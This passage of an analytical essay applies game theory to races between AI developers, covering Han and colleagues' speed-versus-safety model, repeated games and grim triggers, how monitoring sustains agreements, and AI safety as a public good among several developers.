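The prisoner's dilemma covers a third of all possible setback risks in the shortest race but only about a twelfth in the longest. Its range narrows at both ends. In the longest race, the deadlock extends to higher risks because the saved safety costs make up a large part of a developer's income. The stag hunt begins at a lower risk because a cheat wins only a somewhat larger share of each round's market instead of a huge prize. Harmony also becomes possible, since a safe developer earns 0.6 a round even when its rival is unsafe, and at a high setback risk that is better than risking a setback to earn 2.

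In long races, the safety cost matters more than speed. The deadlock in a very long race ends at a setback risk of 2*c*/*b*, which doesn't depend on *s*. A subsidy that halved the safety cost from 1 to 0.5 would lower that threshold from 0.50 to 0.25. In a race of 100 rounds, the same subsidy would lower the threshold by less than 0.01.

#### Should anyone encourage haste?

Han and colleagues conclude that in part of the range for long races, developers are more careful than is good for them, and policy should promote risk-taking. The table above does not support this, because mutual safety becomes the better outcome at 0.50, while always being safe becomes risk-dominant only at 0.64.

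The reversal appears when they add developers that start safe and then copy their rival. They calculate that these developers can resist being displaced by unsafe ones once the risk of a setback reaches only 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.50, the population therefore settles on safe development, although everyone would earn more if all developed unsafely.

This result depends on an odd entry in their payoff table. A developer that copies an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round after the first, so by the model's rule it should face almost the full setback risk, but the table assigns it none. Including that risk raises the lower threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, which is exactly where mutual safety becomes the better outcome. The range in which developers are too careful then disappears.

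Detection can bring the reversal back. If unsafe developers have a 50% chance each round of being caught and losing that round's income, always being safe is risk-dominant at every setback risk, even though two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones when that risk is below 0.33. So a strict enough regime can make developers more careful than their own profits would justify. This is not a general case for promoting haste, and whether the extra care is a problem depends on whose losses count.

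#### Risk that builds up with time

The comparison between short and long races also holds *p* fixed, which is hard to defend. The setback risk depends on the fraction of rounds in which a developer was unsafe, not on their number, so a developer who is always unsafe faces the same risk over 67 rounds as over 667,000. If each unsafe round instead carried its own 0.5% chance of a setback, that developer would face a total risk of about 28% in the 100-round race, making the game a deadlock, and over 99.9% in the 2,500-round race, making it a harmony game. Long races would then favour safety far more than Han and colleagues find, because few developers could be unsafe for that long without a setback.

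Nobody knows how many rounds are left in the real race, so developers act on what they believe. In the journal version of their paper, Han and colleagues note that believing in a race can make it real through its consequences. Their payoffs show one way this could happen. At a setback risk of 0.65, a developer that expects the prize within 100 rounds faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects it after 10,000 faces a stag hunt. If a convincing forecast of early success moved both developers from expecting 10,000 rounds to expecting 100, it would remove the equilibrium in which both are safe, even though neither the technology nor its dangers had changed.

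### When the setback also hurts the rival

So far, an unsafe developer's disaster has not reduced its rival's payoff. In a variant of the model, the safe rival loses a share γ of its own payoff when the disaster happens, so S is multiplied by 1 − γ*p*. The setback is purely private when γ is 0 and fully shared when γ is 1.

Han and colleagues find that this makes almost no difference in short races, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so S is close to zero with or without the disaster. The worst outcome for any developer in this model is to end up with nothing. Papenhausen's developers can fall to −90, so they have much more to lose from a shared catastrophe. The finding is therefore no reason for reassurance if a disaster could leave a developer worse off than if it had never raced.

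Sharing the setback matters more in long races, where the safe developer has income to lose. If the setback is fully shared, the threshold at which safe development becomes risk-dominant rises from 0.64 to 0.74, and harmony disappears. As in the RAND model, precautions no longer protect a developer from an unsafe rival, so both developers being unsafe is always an equilibrium.

Han and colleagues say that sharing the risk in a long race improves welfare because it makes developers less careful in the range where they had been too careful. This apparent benefit comes mostly from correcting an earlier omission, which created that range by sparing the copying developers any setback risk. Full sharing imposes the risk on them, and the range disappears for the same reason as before.

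Their variant also leaves P unchanged. When both developers are unsafe, each still escapes with probability 1 − *p*, as if a single disaster struck both. Separate disasters would be more dangerous, because each developer would need to survive its own and its rival's. With full sharing and independent setbacks, P in a short race becomes (1 − *p*)²*s*/2. For *s* = 1.5, the deadlock then ends at *p* = 0.18 instead of 0.33, and safe becomes risk-dominant at 0.71 instead of 0.78. The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt stays at 0.67, because a lone unsafe developer still faces only its own setback. Sharing therefore matters in a short race if a second unsafe developer adds a second source of danger, mainly because it turns deadlocks into prisoner's dilemmas.

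### Whose welfare?

Han and colleagues call unsafe development the preferred collective outcome when the risk of a setback is below 0.33, and warn that regulation could then be harmful. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, similarly suggests that reluctance to regulate AI may be justified. Han and colleagues say that AI should benefit users as well as developers, but they calculate social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. This leaves out harm to patients, drivers and anyone else an accident might injure.

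Suppose each setback in a short race also does harm worth 1 in units of *B*/*W*, twice a developer's expected payoff when both are safe. If the harm falls on outsiders, mutual unsafety is worse than mutual safety for everyone taken together once the setback risk passes 0.14. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so they still prefer mutual unsafety up to a risk of 0.33. Between 0.14 and 0.33, outsiders lose more from mutual unsafety than the developers gain. If the developers had to bear the harm themselves, the deadlock would end at 0.14 instead of 0.33, and the prisoner's dilemma at 0.40 instead of 0.67.

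Outsiders may also gain when AI arrives sooner. But if their gains rise in proportion to the developers' own, counting them doesn't change the 0.33 threshold, and any extra harm still lowers it. The innovation zone is justified as it stands only if the public gains enough from speed to cover its losses from accidents as well.

A race in the lower zone may therefore still need regulation. Developers there, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's deadlock, have no reason of their own to want rules, so if their haste endangers other people, the pressure for caution has to come from outside the industry.

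## Can repeated interaction keep both developers safe?

In the calculations so far, each developer has either chosen once or committed to one plan for the whole race. Real developers can watch each other and change course, so before skipping precautions, a developer has to consider how its rival will respond. Whether that keeps both safe depends on how the race ends and how soon the rival finds out that precautions were skipped.

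### Known and unknown last rounds

If two developers know they will play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 8, 6, 2 and 0 exactly ten times, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe in every round. In the tenth round, they have no future rounds to protect, so both are unsafe. Since both can predict this, they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will change the tenth, so they are unsafe in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

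The argument works only if unsafe is the dominant choice in the last round. In the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 6, 2 and 0, two developers who trust each other can both be safe in the tenth round, so the unravelling never starts. The argument also requires each developer to be certain that the other reasons this way. If a rival might simply copy its opponent's previous move, being safe in the early rounds can earn a developer a higher total payoff, even when everyone knows which round is last.

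Now suppose that the prisoner's dilemma has no fixed end, and that after each round there is a probability *p* of another. The developers can adopt a grim trigger, which means that both are safe until one of them is unsafe, and from then on both are unsafe for good. A developer that stays safe expects 6/(1 − *p*) in total. One that breaks the arrangement gets 8 once and 2 in every later round, or 8 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) in total. Staying safe is worth more if *p* is above one third. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

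*p* > (T − R) / (T − P).

This is one case of the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, including some that involve unsafe development. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by both keeping to the safe pace. It also remains an equilibrium for both developers to be unsafe in every round. The theorem therefore shows that repetition can make mutual safety possible, but not that it makes it likely.

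The standard version also assumes players face the same game every round, but a technological lead carries over from one round to the next. In Root's model of the United States and China, adding repeated rounds makes competition worse.

### A race that ends when someone wins

Abraham and colleagues argue that the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of the race, which is that AGI is a one-time event. A country that breaks an agreement and wins at once never faces the punishment. They therefore extend their one-shot model, in which haste brings an expected first-mover gain *g* and a shared cost *c*, to a race of uncertain length. In each round, both countries choose to be safe or unsafe. AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*, the countries get their one-shot payoffs, and the race is over. With probability *p* it does not arrive, and each country earns an interim return from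 ordinary progress before the next round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is safe** | C | E |
| **Country is unsafe** | F | D |

#### Fixed strategies

Suppose first that each country commits to one choice until AGI arrives. On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds pass without AGI, so a country expects its one-shot payoff plus that many interim returns. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if

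*g* − *c* < [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (C − F).

The left side is what a country gains in the final round by being unsafe alone, and the right side is what it gives up before then. Neither country needs to observe its rival, because neither will respond.

Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are an added illustration. Let *g* = 16 and *c* = 10, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with C = D = 3 and F = 4. A developer who alone is unsafe then gains 6 in the final round and 1 in every earlier round, so mutual safety is never an equilibrium, however long the race is likely to last.

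They list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier. With fixed strategies, this holds only if safe development earns more than unsafe development during the race (C above F). If C were 5 in the example, mutual safety would be an equilibrium once *p* exceeded about 0.86. With C back at 3 and a shared cost of 25, which made the one-shot game a stag hunt, a high *p* makes cooperation harder. Mutual safety is then an equilibrium only while *p* is below 0.9, because in a longer race the extra 1 per round from unsafe development adds up to more than the 9 that a country loses at the end.

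#### The grim trigger

With a grim trigger, a country that is unsafe once faces an unsafe rival in every later round. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (C − D) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(F − D).

A country that breaks the agreement bears the shared cost *c* whenever AGI arrives, because both countries are unsafe from then on. But it gains a head start only if AGI arrives in that same round, which has probability 1 − *p*. In the example, the condition becomes 10 > 16 − 15*p*, so mutual safety holds if *p* exceeds 0.4.

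The table compares a country's total expected payoffs, using the earlier prizes of 100 for coming first and 20 for coming second:

| *p* | Average rounds until AGI | Both stay safe | Unsafe, rival never responds | Unsafe, rival uses grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 60.75 | 67 | 63.75 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 62 | 68.7 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 72 | 82 | 66 |

When *p* is 0.8, a country gains 10 by being unsafe if its rival doesn't respond, but loses 6 if the rival responds. When *p* is 0.2, the race will probably end before the rival can respond, so the threat of a response is too weak to deter the country from being unsafe.

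Abraham and colleagues find that as *p* approaches 1, the grim trigger works as long as C is greater than D. In the example C and D are equal, and the shared cost is enough on its own to make it work. But the grim trigger can fail in a long race if two unsafe countries earn more per round than two safe ones, as they do in Han and colleagues' model. If D rises from 3 to 4, mutual safety holds only when *p* is between about 0.42 and 0.89. Above that range the punishment is too mild, because a country that sets off a long period of mutual unsafe development earns an extra 1 in each round of it.

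A country must also want to carry out its threat. In a footnote, Abraham and colleagues assume that a country facing a permanently unsafe rival prefers to be unsafe too. This holds whenever D is at least as large as E, since being unsafe also recovers the head start. But if a country that stayed safe earned 4 per round against an unsafe rival while D was 3, it would rather stay safe once *p* exceeded about 0.94. Abraham and colleagues write that this case has the same implication, but the grim trigger, the threat to race for good, would no longer be credible.

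### How soon the rival finds out

The grim trigger requires each country to know what the other did in one round before it chooses in the next, so a round lasts as long as it takes to discover a breach and respond to it. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of three years. Then *p* is about 0.85 if discovery and response take six months, about 0.72 if they take a year, and 0.4 if they take two years and nine months. If the average wait is only six months, *p* falls to 0.4 when discovery and response take about five and a half months. An agreement that is easy to sustain while AGI seems far away can therefore fail as AGI gets closer, even if countries can monitor each other as well as before.

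Discovery may also be uncertain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses a trigger arrangement in which a breach sets off an alarm only with some probability. It suggests that agreements on AI are hard to sustain without reliable monitoring, but it has no measurements of the detection probabilities. In the RAND example, if each unsafe round has a probability *d* of being discovered, the grim trigger works when

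*d* > (6 − 5*p*) / (10*p*).

Detection has to be certain when *p* is 0.4, but a 50% chance is enough when *p* is 0.6, and 25% when *p* is 0.8. A country that cheats undetected faces the same odds if it cheats again, so repeated cheating doesn't change the threshold.

False alarms are a separate problem, because a country using a grim trigger never returns to safe development after an alarm. If *p* is 0.8 and a safe country has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm in each round without AGI, the agreement has a one in six chance of collapsing before AGI arrives, even though nobody has broken it. More sensitive monitoring could raise that chance, which is a good reason to prefer a response that ends once the rival is safe again.

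#### Rivals that respond at once

At the other extreme, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's capabilities continuously and can change speed at any moment. A firm that breaks away gains almost nothing before its rival follows. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger can then sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer it to permanent racing. The proof requires the disaster risk to be low enough that permanent racing is a believable threat. The RAND condition behaves similarly when rounds become very short, because the chance of winning before the rival responds shrinks towards zero. Quick and complete monitoring can thus remove the temptation to race in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help in a deadlock, where the developers prefer both racing to both pacing.

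Whether a firm can restart after stopping also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart. Precise monitoring ensures that their race eventually ends, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Stopping first is much less risky for a firm that can restart. The model also allows each firm to suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. The more the firms trust each other to be rational, the less likely two rational firms are to race forever.

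#### Agreements with a clock

The RAND model keeps *p* constant throughout the race. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing while nobody uses it to advance. The later a country secretly restarts, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up.

In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and one country starts six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, partly because most of its progress came from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. After a 24-month pause, it would need 5.74 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to respond to a secret restart, so deterring one takes more monitoring. When the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months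 into the pause, monitoring costs as much as the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause. Gan's dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so they aren't predictions of when a real agreement would fail. The direction of the effect is more convincing, and it suggests that a long pause would need limits on the growth of computing power or steadily better monitoring.

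A foreseeable end of this kind could also make backward induction apply again. Suppose both countries in the RAND example know that *p* will be below 0.4 from the twentieth round onwards. Both will be unsafe from then on, so neither has any future cooperation to lose by being unsafe in the nineteenth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Gan's model avoids this because it analyses each review period separately, with discovery and response inside the same period. The rival's response makes a country worse off for cheating within that period, so deterrence doesn't depend on the agreement surviving afterwards. Real agreements would be more stable if they also allowed cheating to be discovered and answered this quickly.

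### Copying the rival

In Han and colleagues' model, conditionally safe developers start safe and then copy their rival. This is tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a grim trigger, it has a developer return to safety after its rival does.

#### Why copying barely helps in a short race

In the earlier example of a 100-round race for a prize of 10,000, before accounting for the risk of a setback, an unsafe developer averages 152.4 a round against an always safe rival and 152.0 against a conditionally safe one. The conditionally safe rival is already half a step behind when it responds, and because both developers then move at the same speed, it never catches up and loses the whole prize. It averages about 2 a round, compared with 0.6 for an always safe rival. The setback risk at which safety becomes risk-dominant falls only from 0.775 to 0.769, and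 even that improvement disappears if the conditionally safe developer bears the setback risk of its own unsafe rounds.

This result depends on the rule that the smallest lead wins everything. If the two developers instead had equal chances of winning when only half a step separated them after 67 rounds, an unsafe developer would gain nothing lasting from its first move. Safety would then be risk-dominant at any setback risk above 0.33 instead of 0.78, and 0.33 is also where two safe developers start to do better than two unsafe ones. Real research involves a good deal of luck, so reciprocity may be worth more in a short race than Han and colleagues conclude. Their result fits best where one early shortcut gives a lead that the rival cannot make up.

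*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same winner-takes-all rule and adds a developer that opens with an unsafe round and then copies its rival's previous choice. When it meets a conditionally safe rival, each copies the other, so they take turns being unsafe. With a maximum setback risk of 60%, the unsafe opener's expected payoff is about 62, compared with 59 if both had been safe throughout, so mutual conditional safety is not an equilibrium. With a maximum risk of 90%, its expected payoff is only about 47, and conditional safety becomes the only equilibrium among the strategies in the model.

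Conditional safety does so well at 90% partly because losers can't suffer a setback in this race. A conditionally safe developer that meets an always-unsafe one finishes half a step behind and keeps an average of 16.6, compared with 6.8 if it had been unsafe from the start. The paper notes that deliberately staying behind is then safer than winning. If losers could also suffer setbacks, this advantage would mostly disappear.

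#### Why copying helps in a long race

In a very long race, where the prize hardly matters, copying works much better, because an unsafe developer takes extra market share from its rival only once. After that the rival is unsafe too, so both move at the same speed and split the market equally. A developer deciding whether to be unsafe therefore compares a long period of both being safe with a long period of both being unsafe.

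Copying therefore lowers the setback risk at which safety becomes risk-dominant from 0.64 to 0.50, which is also the risk at which mutual safety becomes the better outcome. This closes the gap between what the developers would prefer and what they do, as an immediate response does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

#### Who needs to detect unsafe work?

These results assume that a developer always sees what its rival did in the previous round. If it notices unsafe work only some of the time, and stays safe whenever it notices nothing, the setback risk needed for safety to be risk-dominant is higher. In the very long race, this threshold rises from 0.50 if the developer always notices to 0.54 if it notices half the time and 0.58 if it notices a quarter of the time. A developer that never notices is always safe, which brings the threshold back to 0.64. Reciprocity therefore works less well when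 developers know less about each other, and AI companies can hide skipped tests more easily than a product launch.

In Han and colleagues' own model, detection costs an unsafe developer that round's income even if the rival never responds. It also weakens the case for copying an unsafe rival, because a developer that turns unsafe in reply can be caught too, while one that stays safe gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught. With the usual numbers and a 10% chance of detection, copying an unsafe rival earns about 1.98 a round before accounting for the risk of a setback, and staying safe earns 0.84. With a 50% chance, copying earns 1.5 and staying safe earns 1.8. The two strategies earn the same at about 43%. Reciprocity is therefore most useful where rivals can see each other's shortcuts but customers and regulators mostly can't, as might happen among a few companies whose researchers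 know each other's methods well.

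## What changes when there are more than two developers?

A developer with one rival can watch it, bargain with it and respond to what it does. With four rivals, a developer's spending on safety may benefit all of them, and a shortcut by any one of them may undo the others' precautions. Economists study the spending problem with the public goods game, which the first section introduced with two players.

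### Safety as a public good

Suppose each of *N* developers can spend 1 on safety, and each contribution produces a total benefit of *m*, which all of them share equally. If *k* developers contribute, each contributor's payoff is *mk*/*N* − 1 and every other developer's is *mk*/*N*. A developer gets back only *m*/*N* from its own contribution. When *m* is between 1 and *N*, this is less than the 1 it spent, so not contributing is the dominant strategy, even though every developer is better off if all contribute than if none do.

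With five developers and *m* = 3, each contribution returns 0.6 to every developer:

| Other developers that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for contributing** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| **Payoff for not contributing** | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

A developer always does 0.4 better by not contributing, but if all five reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of 2. The prisoner's dilemma in the first section is the same game with two contributors and *m* = 1.5. A developer's gains in that game, for each unit it can spend, are R = 0.5, T = 0.75, P = 0 and S = −0.25.

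The larger group does have the advantage that an agreement can be worth making before everyone has joined. If two of the five developers agree to contribute only if the other does, each gains 0.2, even though each of the other three gains 1.2 without contributing.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because companies pay for precautions themselves but can't capture all the benefits. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the same reasoning to preparing for accidents that prevention fails to stop. Whoever slows development, deploys less widely or pays for emergency capacity bears the costs, while the benefits spread across society.

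A developer may still contribute if its own return is high enough. If one of the five developers received 40% of the benefit instead of 20%, every unit it spent would return 1.2, and it would contribute whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be in this position. Safety work can also improve a company's own products, for example by making them more reliable. If each contribution brought the contributor an extra 0.5, its return would be 1.1, and contributing would be dominant for all five. But developers may have the least reason to share safety work that improves their own products, since Blomquist and colleagues also warn that states may refuse to share safety advances that make AI more capable.

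The effect of adding developers depends on whether they have to divide the benefit. If they do, and *m* is fixed at 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 in a group of five but only 0.3 in a group of ten. A published research finding, by contrast, can be just as useful to ten developers as to two. If each contribution is worth 0.6 to every developer, a developer gains 0.4 by free-riding in a group of any size, but the loss to each developer when all free-ride instead of contributing rises from 0.2 with two developers to 2 with five and 5 with ten.

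### How efforts combine

So far, each contribution has added the same amount of safety. But Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for many public goods, the smallest or the largest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. If many builders strengthen one wall, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, attackers will go over the lowest part. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest matters.

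Each rule produces a different game between two developers. In the table, being safe lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and each developer receives a benefit of 1.5 if both are safe. Only the benefit from a single safe developer changes from rule to rule.

| How efforts combine | Benefit to each if only one is safe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
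| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| Best shot | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Like chicken, but with R equal to S |

#### Additive safety

Blomquist and colleagues give the example of developing shared standards for assessing AI systems, which requires work from many organisations. Each test or piece of evidence improves the standards a little, so each organisation is tempted to leave the work to others.

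Additive safety produces a prisoner's dilemma only if every contribution is worth less to the contributor than it costs. In practice, the first safety tests may be worth far more than later ones. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives an example in which contributing costs 2, the first contribution is worth 3 to each of two countries, and a second adds only 1. The payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, which is a game of chicken. A country will contribute if it is sure that the other won't. Similarly, when Varian assumes diminishing returns to effort, the person with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides.

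#### Weakest-link safety

If several companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded company. One company can also set the level of safety for all by causing a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a single developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, because a disaster might destroy public trust. Both examples match the case in the two-developer model where nearly all the harm comes with the first unsafe developer.

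A developer gains nothing here by investing more than the others, and its best reply, according to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), is to match the lowest investment among them. It also gains nothing by free-riding, because the benefit disappears if it doesn't contribute. Hirshleifer concludes that weakest-link goods are much less underprovided than additive ones. He suggests that this helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

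That conclusion is too optimistic for a large group whose members don't trust each other. With two developers, being safe is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 67% likely to be safe. With five, the chance that all four others will be safe must be above 67%. If their choices are independent, a developer must be about 90% sure that each of the others will be safe.

Differences between developers make the problem worse when safety depends on the weakest link. Varian finds that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then determines how reliable the system is. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low ratio, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, it tends to rise with group size, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a high ratio.

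A harmful action tends to become more likely as more people can each take it alone, even if they all mean well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions this effect, which is known as the "unilateralist's curse". If each developer has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers and 23% with five.

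Some kinds of safety may instead require a minimum total effort, with no benefit below it. Mengesha cites climate change experiments in which players wanted to cooperate, but investment collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. AI developers have the same difficulty because they disagree about how much risk is tolerable and can't tell how others would respond to a warning.

#### Best-shot safety

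One successful research project might protect everyone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that this could be an advance in robustness or in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. With the payoffs in the table, a developer is better off doing the research if nobody else will, but would much rather benefit from someone else's work.

This leaves open who should do it. If two identical developers can't coordinate, then in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each does the research with probability 1/3, which makes doing it and not doing it equally good for the other. The chance that neither does it is 44%. With five developers, each does the research slightly less than 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody does it rises to 60%. Having more organisations capable of solving a problem can therefore make it less likely that any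 of them will try.

If developers choose in turn and the second can see the first one's choice, both will be safe in a weakest-link game, but in a best-shot game the first will do nothing, knowing that the second will then do the research. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people choose in sequence and found, as theory predicts, the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. Their result is less encouraging for developers who must choose without seeing what others have done, because choosing in sequence removes the trust problem from a weakest-link game.

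AI Impacts (2016), a group that researches the future of AI, is more hopeful about best-shot safety than Hirshleifer, who finds that the best-shot rule makes underprovision worse. It compares the technical problem of making superintelligence safe to defending the Earth against an asteroid, which a single country might find worth doing for its own benefit. It therefore argues that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve the problem if they weren't racing.

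Both can be right, depending on what the research costs. If it is worth 1.5 to each of two developers and costs 1, either developer gains by paying for it alone. If it costs 2, neither will pay for it alone, but each would gain 0.5 by splitting the cost. The asteroid comparison works only if one country's own benefit covers the whole cost.

A discovery also protects people only from the developers that use it. Finding a new safety technique may be a best-shot problem, but if the technique makes AI slower or more expensive, getting every developer to adopt it is a weakest-link problem. AI Impacts treats refraining from a race as a separate problem of "mutual restraint". As with weakest-link safety, one country can spoil the result, but here that country may also win a prize. In the weakest-link matrix, the prize raises T, and if T exceeds R, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

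### Why one unsafe developer is enough

Han and colleagues extend their race to *N* developers. All the safe ones move at speed 1 and all the unsafe ones at speed *s*, and the fastest share the prize. In a short race, where the income from each round hardly matters, the payoffs are again simple when measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds. If *p* is the setback risk, they are:

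- 1/*N* for each developer if all are safe
- (1 − *p*)*s*/*N* for each developer if all are unsafe
- (1 − *p*)*s* for a developer that is unsafe alone
- approximately 0 for a safe developer if anyone else is unsafe

Adding developers doesn't change whether they prefer mutual safety to mutual unsafety. Mutual safety is better when 1/*N* exceeds (1 − *p*)*s*/*N*. The *N* cancels because the developers divide the prize equally in both cases, so the threshold is still *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

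It does change what a developer gains by breaking away. If all the others are safe, a developer gets 1/*N* by being safe and (1 − *p*)*s* by being unsafe. Mutual safety is therefore an equilibrium only if 1/*N* > (1 − *p*)*s*, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(*Ns*).

With five developers, each gets a fifth of the prize if all are safe, while a lone unsafe developer takes all of it. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the setback risk is 0.8. With two developers, each gets 0.5 if both are safe, and one that switches to unsafe gets 0.3, so neither has a reason to switch. With five, each gets 0.2 if all are safe, but one that switches still gets 0.3. Being safe is now dominated, and all five end up unsafe, with 0.06 each. Adding three developers turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the setback risk is the same.

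The threshold at which imitation favours safety rises even further. Han and colleagues extend the risk-dominance test by adding up each strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers in a group. A safe developer earns a share of the prize in only one of these mixes, the one where everybody is safe, so its total is 1/*N*. An unsafe developer can win in every mix and shares the prize only with the other unsafe ones. Its total is (1 − *p*)*s* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). Writing *H* for the sum in brackets, safety is favoured when

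*p* > 1 − 1/(*NHs*).

With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Developers | Mutual safety is better above | Mutual safety is an equilibrium above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Han and colleagues explain the last column by noting that a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then wins the race. They say the compliance zone, where imitation leads to safety, disappears as more developers join. With five developers, the zone still covers setback risks above 0.94, but only an extraordinarily dangerous technology would carry such a risk.

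Developers also need much more trust in one another. At a setback risk of 0.9, mutual safety is an equilibrium with either two or five developers. With two, a developer does better by being safe if it thinks there is at least an 18% chance that its rival will be safe. With five, it needs to be about 87% sure of each of the other four. An agreement that leaves out one developer doesn't help its members in this race, because the outsider takes the whole prize. In the public goods game, by contrast, an agreement between only two of the five developers could benefit them both.

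#### How much depends on winner-takes-all

These results depend on a faster developer always beating a slower one. If each developer's chance of winning were instead proportional to its speed, a lone unsafe developer among five would win only 27% of the time, and mutual safety would be an equilibrium whenever the setback risk exceeded 0.51. With two developers the threshold would be 0.44, and it would never rise above 0.56 however many joined. Additional competitors therefore seriously threaten mutual safety if a shortcut practically guarantees victory, but only modestly if research involves a lot of luck.

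#### Crowded markets

In a very long race, extra developers also change which outcome is better for the group. All the developers split the same market income *b*, but each safe developer still pays the full safety cost *c*. Mutual safety is better only if the setback risk is above *Nc*/*b*, where *N* is the number of developers. In a market worth 6 per round with a safety cost of 1, that threshold is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five. Below the threshold, the game is a deadlock, and all the developers would rather be unsafe.

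In *Humans Are More Diverse*, groups of three to five language models play the game with a market income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, whatever the group size. Five safe companies would therefore each lose 0.2 per round before any prize, while five unsafe ones would each earn 0.8. This happens because more companies share the same total income. If total income grew in proportion to the number of developers, the threshold would stay the same.

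Reciprocity can still help in long races. In Han and colleagues' model, a conditionally safe developer stays safe only if everyone in its group was safe in the previous round. Their payoffs leave out the setback risk from this developer's own unsafe rounds. If that risk is included, the strategy becomes risk-dominant exactly where mutual safety becomes the better outcome, for any number of developers. But mistakes easily disrupt this strategy. If a safe developer wrongly appears unsafe in 5% of rounds, a developer with one safe rival sees a false alarm in 5% of rounds, and a developer with four safe rivals sees at least one in about 19%.

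### When developers compete with only some rivals

In Han and colleagues' model, any developer may compete with any other. Real companies compete with some firms and not others, and a few large ones compete in many markets. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulates this by placing developers on networks. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. It runs a separate two-player race against every developer it is linked to, and its payoffs are added up. Developers then sometimes copy a neighbour's strategy, and are more likely to do so if the neighbour earned more.

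Limiting the number of rivals made almost no difference by itself. On a square grid where each developer raced only its four or eight nearest neighbours, the results were nearly the same as when everyone raced everyone.

Inequality in the number of links made a large difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues built networks of 1,000 developers that averaged about four links each, with a few "hubs" that had far more. Unsafe development became less common in almost all the settings they tried, especially in networks with many triangles, where two rivals of the same developer also tend to be rivals of each other. In short races, unequal links narrowed the range of risks that called for regulation but didn't eliminate it. They helped most when the setback risk was fairly high and didn't help at the low end of the dilemma zone.

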